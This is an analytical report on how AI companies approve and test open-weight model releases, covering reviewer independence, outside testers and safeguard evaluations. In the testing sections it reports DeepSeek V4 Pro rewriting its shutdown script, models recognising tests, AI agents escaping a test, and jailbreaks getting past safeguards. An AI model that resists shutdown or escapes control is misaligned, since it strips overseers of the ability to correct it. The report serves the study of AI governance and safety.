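China's government had already told many companies to set up committees of this kind. Under its trial measures for science and technology ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, an organisation that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, with a chair and vice chairs, and must include people with scientific, ethical and legal backgrounds.

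DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum of seven members, which suggests that the company designed it with the measures in mind. But the measures also require some members from outside the organisation, whereas the press accounts describe a committee of DeepSeek's own staff that may invite outside experts. If those experts attend only as guests, the committee might not meet the legal requirement, though DeepSeek could have another committee that does.

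The 2023 measures mainly cover whether research and development may go ahead and which projects need closer examination. Some AI projects, including the development of systems that can mobilise public opinion, need a further review by outside experts. The measures do not require a company to hold a vote before it publishes a model's weights, so DeepSeek's rule that the committee must approve open releases from L2 upwards seems to go beyond them. DeepSeek would still be obliged to have a committee if it dropped that rule.

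### Thinking Machines and Google

It is unclear who at Thinking Machines approved the release of Inkling. The four outside organisations' findings could inform the decision, but testing a model for a company does not give an outside organisation the right to block its release.

Mira Murati, the company's chief executive and co-founder, probably had the final say. Press reports about its 2025 funding round said that her board vote outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. If those terms still applied in July 2026, the directors could not have stopped Inkling's release without her agreement. This is an inference from how the company is run, and Murati may have left the decision to someone else.

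Google described part of the release process for its open Gemma models in the model card for Gemma 3, released in March 2025. Staff outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" to inform the decision on release. They keep the test questions from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass, and report the results to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. This places the council between the testers and the decision, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the card does not specify whether the council can approve or refuse a release.

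### The approval chains compared

The rules differ most in what happens when a reviewer objects. At OpenAI and Meta, a senior executive can overrule the people who assessed the risk, while at DeepSeek the reviewing committee must agree before the company releases a more capable model. The last column of the table lists the bodies that could intervene before publication, since a body that can intervene only afterwards has no real power to stop an open release.

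The entries for OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek list formal powers from the companies' published rules, except for Altman's role as proposer, which comes from his public announcements. The entries for Inkling and Gemma 3 are less certain because they are not based on a full set of approval rules.

| Release or rules | Proposer | Reviewer | Approver | Overseer | Who could stop a release beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
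| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Altman, publicly | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or designee; the board and its committee, if they knew in time |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) | Not specified | Research or product teams, with other specialists as needed | "A leadership team" | Senior decision-makers, through a central review process | The leadership team |
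| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Not specified | Research or product teams, with other specialists as needed | Chief AI Officer; one passage also allows the Director of Alignment and Risk | Internal governance function and the board, in general terms | Chief AI Officer; the director can demand more work but has no veto |
| DeepSeek, L2 and L3 models (2026) | Not specified in press accounts | Evaluation staff and the ethics committee | Ethics committee | The same committee | Ethics committee |
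| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Unclear | Internal testers and four outside organisations | Unclear, possibly Murati | Board, on which Murati reportedly had a controlling vote | Probably Murati |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | Unclear | Separate internal testers, who report to the Responsibility and Safety Council | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, possibly the council |

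## How independent the internal reviewers are from commercial leadership

OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so a member who argues against a launch may be disagreeing with the people who will decide whether to reappoint them.

Outsiders can't observe whether the group gives in to such pressure. But they can often check the conditions that make pressure easier or harder to resist:

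1. Who appoints the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who is their boss, and who sets their budget?
3. Can they block a release, or only advise against it?
4. Can they go to the board without asking the executives they disagree with?
5. Does anyone else audit their work?
6. Does their pay depend on the company's launches or share price?

The reviewers' budget matters especially for open-weight models, because testing them with malicious fine-tuning takes computing power and skilled engineers that the company also needs for its products. An executive could weaken the test by giving the reviewers less of either, without editing their findings.

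### What twelve companies promise

Most companies' published policies answer few of these questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on established practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

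Two of the criteria directly concern independence. One is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to oversee risk and challenge colleagues who bring in revenue. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar post. The other is internal audit, in which employees outside a team check whether it follows the company's rules. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

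The field's youth does not fully explain the low governance scores, since companies already know how to do things like appoint a risk officer. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would score 75%. The same exercise would yield only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, probably because nobody yet knows how to do that well.

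Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures written promises, so a company may have auditors that its AI framework doesn't mention. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow a model that staff at SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped to develop. A company could reasonably dispute its exact score, but it would be harder to dispute that most of the frameworks did not mention a risk officer.

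### OpenAI's safety staff

The Safety Advisory Group depends on tests that other employees run. For several years a Preparedness team did much of this work. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to a different job in July 2024, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

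In both accounts, a different senior person is responsible for each type of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Who can overrule or dismiss Jain matters more for independence, and OpenAI did not address that in its statement. Dividing the work may make it harder for one person to see a problem that affects several types of risk, such as a general improvement at long tasks that helps with both hacking and laboratory planning.

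In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Superalignment did not review releases, but its case shows why a promised budget is weak protection for a safety team if the leaders who promised it can later spend it on something else.

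OpenAI also released the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It went ahead because the scores and trial users' reactions were good, and later said that this had been the wrong decision. Reviewers are often at this disadvantage, with only a vague impression to set against the product team's numbers.

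However, safety reviews do sometimes delay or halt OpenAI's launches. The company delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more tests. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of a hosted model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The second decision was expensive and public, so it is good evidence that leadership will act on bad results, at least when they are clear.

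### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release that the chief executive wants. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. The others were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman left that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

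The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to both the board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government.

According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), Christiano had warned that people could soon lose control of AI irreversibly, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The board is unlikely to have chosen him if it wanted a compliant committee. The Foundation praised him in its announcement as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

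Press reports slightly overstated his position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This arguably makes him more independent, since he can hear the commercial discussion without sharing responsibility for the company's profits. Jordan News also described the committee as having final authority over new models, but the chief executive decides whether to release them, and the committee can halt a release only if it intervenes in time.

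The committee has other ties to the business. Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation holds a large stake in the company, so the money it can give to charity depends partly on the company's value. Tech Brew, again drawing on The New Yorker, described the board as filled with Altman's allies. Someone who supports Altman as chief executive may still vote against a particular release, but Christiano is one member and the others could outvote him.

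Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) also reported concern that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. The Foundation said that in his government post Christiano would take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. This recusal protects the government's reviews from OpenAI's influence but does not affect OpenAI's internal reviews.

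### Resignations and dismissals

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson blamed the culture rather than the lack of any particular rule. He wrote that his colleagues were clever and tried to make good choices, but that there was not enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

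According to Constantin, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures would add some of the backup that Robinson wanted, but OpenAI did not directly address his complaint about pace in its reply.

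His main example, OpenAI's failure to stop AI agents from escaping a test, did not involve published weights. But his comparison fits an open release particularly well, because the company has no live monitoring to catch what the review misses.

When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October and wrote that safety commitments were hard to verify and make credible, which encouraged companies to cut corners (Fortune, 2024).

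These three saw the company from different jobs over more than two years, so their shared complaint is hard to dismiss as a personal quarrel. Still, people who resign are a poor sample of a workforce, because employees who are satisfied with the safety process seldom write essays about it, and unhappy ones who want to stay have good reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson left. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published the letter. They feared that the dismissals, and how OpenAI had talked about them, would discourage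 colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the escaped agents, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

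Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI gave no details. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, though a researcher may break a rule for good reasons. OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. None of the five is known to have had a formal vote on a release, but colleagues who do review releases will have noticed that OpenAI decides for itself when contact with outsiders becomes a breach of trust.

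### Meta's risk director and the Chief AI Officer

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, leads the group that builds the company's most advanced models and also supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. He is therefore responsible both for producing a successful model and for deciding whether it is too dangerous to release.

Under the framework, the director also depends on the Chief AI Officer for resources. Meta promises that this officer will provide enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work, but does not say who would settle a disagreement about how much is enough. The director writes the published risk reports and handles updates to the framework, so Wang supervises the person who drafts the rules meant to constrain him.

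Meta says it manages risk through "Lines of Defense", a model that many banks use. In its usual form, the teams that run a business manage their own risks, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Meta's director does much of the work of a risk department but reports to the head of the business being checked. The company's internal governance function is further from the product, but Meta does not say who leads that function or promise that it will examine a given model before the weights are released.

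In November 2023, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had existed since 2019. Most members joined the group that made generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. These reviewers could now influence a model while colleagues were still building it, but they reported to managers who were also responsible for launching products.

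In January 2024 Meta moved FAIR, the research lab that had made the first Llama, under its chief product officer, Chris Cox. This brought the lab closer to the product teams, but it is weaker evidence that review became less independent. FAIR's leaders had been among the strongest advocates of releasing Llama 2, so the move did not weaken a group that was urging caution. However, research and product staff who disagreed about a release would now take the dispute to the same executive.

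### Who sits on DeepSeek's committee

DeepSeek's ethics committee can block the release of a more capable model, but its members include product and operations staff, who have an interest in releases going ahead.

DeepSeek's voting rule is not public, so outsiders don't know how many committee members must agree to a release. Suppose the committee has one member from each of the seven departments it draws on, and that management, model development, product and operations favour a release while safety, legal and policy oppose it. Under a simple majority rule, the release would be approved by four votes to three. If approval needed two thirds, it would take five votes, so at least one of the safety, legal and policy members would have to agree. If approval had to be unanimous, the safety member alone could stop the release.

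According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy also requires strict organisational independence at a lower level, between the teams that evaluate safety and those that manage releases. Without it, a release manager could pressure the evaluators to rate a borderline result L1, and the model would never reach the committee.

The separation would be more convincing if DeepSeek explained who appoints the evaluators and where the two reporting lines meet. Liang Wenfeng, the founder, presumably heads both. The policy is also only days old, so no release has yet shown whether the separation works.

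### The answers side by side

The table covers the people or bodies that review risk most directly. "Not public" means the company may well have a rule that outsiders cannot see.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk | DeepSeek's ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | Leadership, for renewable one-year terms | Not public; presumably the Chief AI Officer has a large say | Not public |
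| Who is the boss, and who sets the budget? | Advises leadership; budget not public | Chief AI Officer, for both | Not public |
| Can they block a release? | No | No | Yes, at L2 and L3 |
| Can they go straight to the board? | No guaranteed route; executives brief the board's committee | No guaranteed route | Not public |
| Who audits them? | The board's committee can review decisions | Internal governance function, periodically | Not public |
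| Does pay depend on launches or share price? | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Much less is known about the other developers. At Thinking Machines, Mira Murati reportedly controls the board, so reviewers would have nobody above her to appeal to. Google keeps its Gemma testers separate from the developers, but it is unclear who chooses the council the testers report to. It is also unclear who at Mistral reviews a model's risks, or whether those people answer to the executives who choose which models to sell.

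No company in the table discloses how it pays its reviewers. OpenAI and Meta give many employees shares, so a reviewer may lose money if a delay lowers the company's value. This incentive to avoid delays is probably weaker for an open release than for a flagship product, because OpenAI earned nothing directly from downloads of gpt-oss. A bonus for launching on time would be a more serious problem, and a company could publicly rule one out without revealing salaries.

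### Protection for staff who report problems

A company can also use shares to keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit documents, to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from such promises. Without that change, Robinson might have had to give up a large part of his pay to publish his essay.

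OpenAI had a procedure for reporting breaches of its framework in 2025, but Meta was still developing one when it published its new framework. Meta's employees will be able to report a breach or a serious public danger confidentially or anonymously and will receive regular updates. Meta also promises not to punish anyone who reports in good faith or refuses to do something unlawful.

Meta will ultimately pass all these reports to the Chief AI Officer, the risk director and the governance function. Suppose an engineer discovers that the Chief AI Officer approved an open release before staff had finished the required fine-tuning tests. The engineer's report would go to the Chief AI Officer and to the risk director, who is the officer's subordinate. Even an anonymous report could reveal who the engineer is, because only a few people may have known about the unfinished tests. Of the recipients,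 only the governance function has some distance from the decision.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives reviewers at the largest developers some protection that does not depend on company policy. Since January 2026, it has barred those developers from punishing risk staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers, including Meta, must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

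According to Stelling and colleagues, the same law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague promises also weaken the protection, because an employee can more easily show that a required test did not happen than that a leader wrongly judged a risk to be acceptable. The law would probably not have settled the dispute over the three researchers, because the recipients it lists do not include nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

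It is unclear whether DeepSeek offers its staff any comparable protection.

### The case for in-house review

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show why companies want internal reviewers. The researchers used the company's own training system, compared the model with an unreleased version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and knew which biology data OpenAI had left out. Few companies would give outsiders all of this before a launch, and some of the details would be dangerous if they spread. Staff who work beside the developers can also raise concerns early enough to change the training data.

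These are good reasons to employ reviewers, but employees can review a launch without answering to the executive who wants it. Internal auditors are employees with wide access to a company's records, yet at many large companies the head of audit reports to a committee of the board. OpenAI could similarly require its Safety and Security Committee to agree before leadership replaces the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, without reducing the group's access.

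The argument from expertise is weaker. OpenAI's staff know its models best, but they asked specialists to help with the biology tests. Robinson also distinguished between understanding AI and knowing how to run a dangerous operation safely. AI companies don't have the second kind of knowledge, he wrote, "but other people do", referring to the nuclear industry.

Advocates of separating reviewers from the teams they review tend to underrate the risk that reviewers who act as police may hear about problems later. An engineer who sees a worrying result may mention it to a colleague at the next desk long before telling an auditor. DeepSeek will face this difficulty if it keeps its evaluators strictly apart. Meta's arrangement, whatever its other faults, probably avoids it.

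Meta's arrangement also makes one person clearly accountable, because a named executive who approved a release cannot blame a bad decision on other members of a committee. But the board can hold the Chief AI Officer to account only if it learns what the reviewers advised, and the reviewers' findings and the staff's complaints both pass through that officer. For an open release, the board would also need to learn of a disagreement before publication. Meta could keep its single approver and still let the director take an objection to the board while the weights are private.

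## What outside reviewers could check before and after release

Outside reviewers do not answer to the executive who wants a release, which is their main advantage over a company's own staff. Before the release, though, the company decides what the reviewers see and how long they have. Once the weights are public, anyone with the right skills and computers can test the model without permission, but the company can no longer withdraw it.

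### What METR saw of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its malicious fine-tuning method before it released gpt-oss-120b. They were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws. METR published its own account of the review.

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. The draft's results also came from o4-mini. According to OpenAI, the reviewers had an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' advice.

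The reviewers saw the method before the main experiment, so they could still suggest changes to it. But METR could not confirm the results. It read the published paper to see which of its suggestions OpenAI had followed, and it does not report testing the attacked model or seeing transcripts from it.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and propose either a better way of bringing out dangerous abilities or an additional test. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. The time limit would have ruled out a study in which volunteers spend months working with the altered model. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR made one, which it considered low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

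OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR wrote that it had not assessed the merits of a release or the model's overall abilities. METR did not endorse the release, though someone who sees its name in the model card could easily think it did.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table shows eight, apparently because METR left out one that it considered only partly addressed.

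Several of the changes affected what the public later learned. OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures, and added procedures with deliberate errors to the attacked model's training. It also reported how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. Without that breakdown, readers might not have learned that gpt-oss scored 0 on one biology test mainly because it refused to answer.

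On the reviewers' advice, OpenAI also added a troubleshooting test based on unpublished procedures. This test is almost certainly TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open models, so outside advice seems to have produced the study's least reassuring comparison.

### The thresholds OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI only partly followed one urgent recommendation, which was about how it decides that a model is "High". METR wanted clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and the reasons for those criteria. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors.

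METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they want. Outsiders can rely on this only if they can later check what the company wrote down and when. For example, the attacked version of gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, which is almost 26 points below OpenAI's threshold if that was 54%, the stricter of its two expert baselines, but less than two points below if it was 30%.

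OpenAI's model card gives one figure, an "indicative threshold" of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which is the score of a strong human expert. But OpenAI did not explain how it combines the tests into a rating. That matters because the attacked model scored far above the experts on one biology test and below them on others.

METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged from one release to the next. It acknowledged that this is difficult when a company adds new tests, and suggested that the company instead share any updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before running the tests.

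In the model card, OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR wrote that OpenAI had not published clear criteria. Someone who read only the card would probably think the question was settled.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, in METR's discussion of the threshold criteria, mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the thresholds, but they don't know what the differences were.

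### What the other two reviewers added

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they marked urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. These totals do not quite fit METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have split or reclassified a recommendation.

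OpenAI explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. These presumably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all of METR's recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA. Another was to let the model try several approaches in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had already done this in some of the cybersecurity tests and expected little from extending it to the other evaluations.

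The third would have measured what someone could do with open and closed models together. An attacker might use a strong closed model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse the harmless questions in most of its biology tests, so the comparison would reveal little. That is a fair objection to the method, but it leaves open what an attacker could do with both, because an attacker's real requests are the ones a closed model is likely to refuse.

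SecureBio commented on the method and also tested the attacked version of gpt-oss. The tests included biological design tasks and attempts by SecureBio's own staff to get dangerous help from the model. The model generally did better than DeepSeek's R1 but, according to OpenAI, was less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Taken alone, this suggested that gpt-oss would be the strongest open model in biology. But two more Chinese models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI itself compared them with gpt-oss. Its conclusion that the release would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology depends heavily on those two models, so the outside test did not confirm the comparison that mattered most.

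### Inkling's four testers

Thinking Machines gave its outside testers early access to Inkling itself, whereas METR had worked from documents. The table lists the areas Thinking Machines assigned to the four organisations, along with the conclusions in the Inkling model card.

| Tester | What it looked for | The company's conclusion in that area |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Answers that broke the company's rules for the model | Inkling sometimes complied with role-play or indirectly worded requests on harmful topics |
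| Handshake AI | Harmful conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety | No separate result in the model card |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | No material help beyond what other open models offer |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested | Materially less capable than the leading models |

These conclusions also draw on Thinking Machines Lab's own tests, and the model card does not separate those results from the outside testers'. The card does not name the testers either, and the company named them only after it had published the weights. A reader cannot tell from the card whether FAR.AI, for instance, would agree that Inkling gave no material help with weapons, or what FAR.AI tried before the company reached that conclusion.

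None of the four appears to have published a separate report on Inkling. They may have found nothing worth adding, or their contracts may have barred them from publishing. As a result, they left less public evidence than METR did, despite having better access to the model they were testing. METR saw only documents, but it reported that OpenAI was keeping its thresholds secret, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its model card.

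Other developers have also started using outside testers. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the Chinese company Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026.

OpenAI has since made more lasting arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. It is unclear whether any of the scopes includes open-weight models. If one does, the right to ask for a delay would matter more than for a hosted model, because OpenAI could release the weights before the public had read the assessment.

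### Testing DeepSeek's model after release

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, an update to its V4 Pro model, on 13 August 2026. It then paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to assess the model. According to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Concordia published its findings on 25 November, when the weights had been public for 104 days.

The contract gave Concordia more freedom than METR had. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

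Concordia has reasons to stay on good terms with DeepSeek, which might hire it again and whose new risk policy uses red lines that Concordia helped write. But Concordia published several unflattering results, so there is little sign that it went easy on its client.

Concordia examined cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the new model with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, the new model was less capable of harm than both the best open model and the best closed one. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It did better than human experts on some biology tests.

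The most useful part for judging an open release is the comparison of the model with and without guardrails. Guardrails are filters that a host runs around the model, so people who download the weights get the model without them. In tests where the model could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script, it did so in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

Concordia AI also used jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's refusals, and adapted them as the model responded. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

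The shutdown result calls for some caution because Concordia noticed that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests. This might make a model behave better than usual, or it might lead the model to treat the tests as a puzzle and do something it would not do in real use. It is unclear which effect was stronger. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described similar behaviour a month earlier, citing a Chinese AI safety group that found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

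The finding that V4 Pro's safeguards are weak is better supported, because testers with different interests reached it. FAR.AI, which had tested Inkling, found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, according to Stan. Thinking Machines, a competitor, tested several companies' models on FORTRESS, a set of prompts about threats to public safety. The April version of V4 Pro scored 36% on the adversarial prompts, compared with 78% for Inkling and 96% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

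Concordia tested V4 Pro through a programming interface, as a customer would, although anyone could download the weights. This kind of testing can show what people can get from a model with clever prompts, but not what they could get by fine-tuning it, so Concordia's results probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

### When the tester has something to sell

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had trained the model in controlled environments to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

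Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to wait about two weeks before publishing the weights while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. A few partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

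On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They did not work against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful protection against misuse and had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. It acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

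Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a cheap open model that is good at programming competes with it directly. In the report, Anthropic also defends its earlier decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because of similar abilities. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points to substantial commercial interests in the wider dispute, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models. Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's findings.

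Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities is supported by an assessment that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published twelve days earlier. Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. CAISI has no products to sell, but it belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI. Anyone can also check Anthropic's results by downloading GLM-5.3 and trying the same attacks, which would not be possible with a closed model.

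The comparison between the two companies' safeguards is less informative than it seems. Claude's hosted safeguards have no equivalent in a downloaded model, and someone could have trained away GLM-5.3's refusals even if all of Anthropic's simple attacks had failed. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but added that users who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

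The attacks used simple techniques, so an outside tester could probably have found the weakness during the two weeks when Z.ai was holding the weights back. Z.ai could then have delayed the release further or made the model worse at hacking.

Enkrypt AI, which tested two of Mistral's models in 2025, had a different commercial interest because it sells security testing and filters for AI systems. That May, it reported that Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, which accept images as well as text, gave unsafe answers to 68% of its harmful prompts. It also said they were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text that sexually exploited children, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about weapons.

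Ratios like these can exaggerate or understate a problem, depending on how often the safer model fails. A model that is 60 times worse fails in 60 of every 100 attempts if the safer model fails once in 100, but in only 6 of every 100 if the safer model fails once in 1,000. The 68% figure is therefore a better guide to how the models behaved, although it depends on how Enkrypt chose its prompts.

Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with the child-protection organisation Thorn and would examine the report in detail. It is unclear whether Mistral changed either model as a result. By then, Pixtral 12B had been available under Apache 2.0 for about eight months, so a correction could not have changed the copies people already had.

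### What a late finding can still change

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can never restrict or withdraw the model. Findings made after release can still help people who want to use the model safely.

Many users access open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can act on a reviewer's findings. A host that reads Concordia's report can put filters around V4 Pro and might get something like the 12% result instead of the 40% one. Thinking Machines Lab likewise told developers not to rely on Inkling's refusals alone and suggested adding a filter such as Llama Guard to catch role-play prompts, but an attacker with a private copy won't add such filters.

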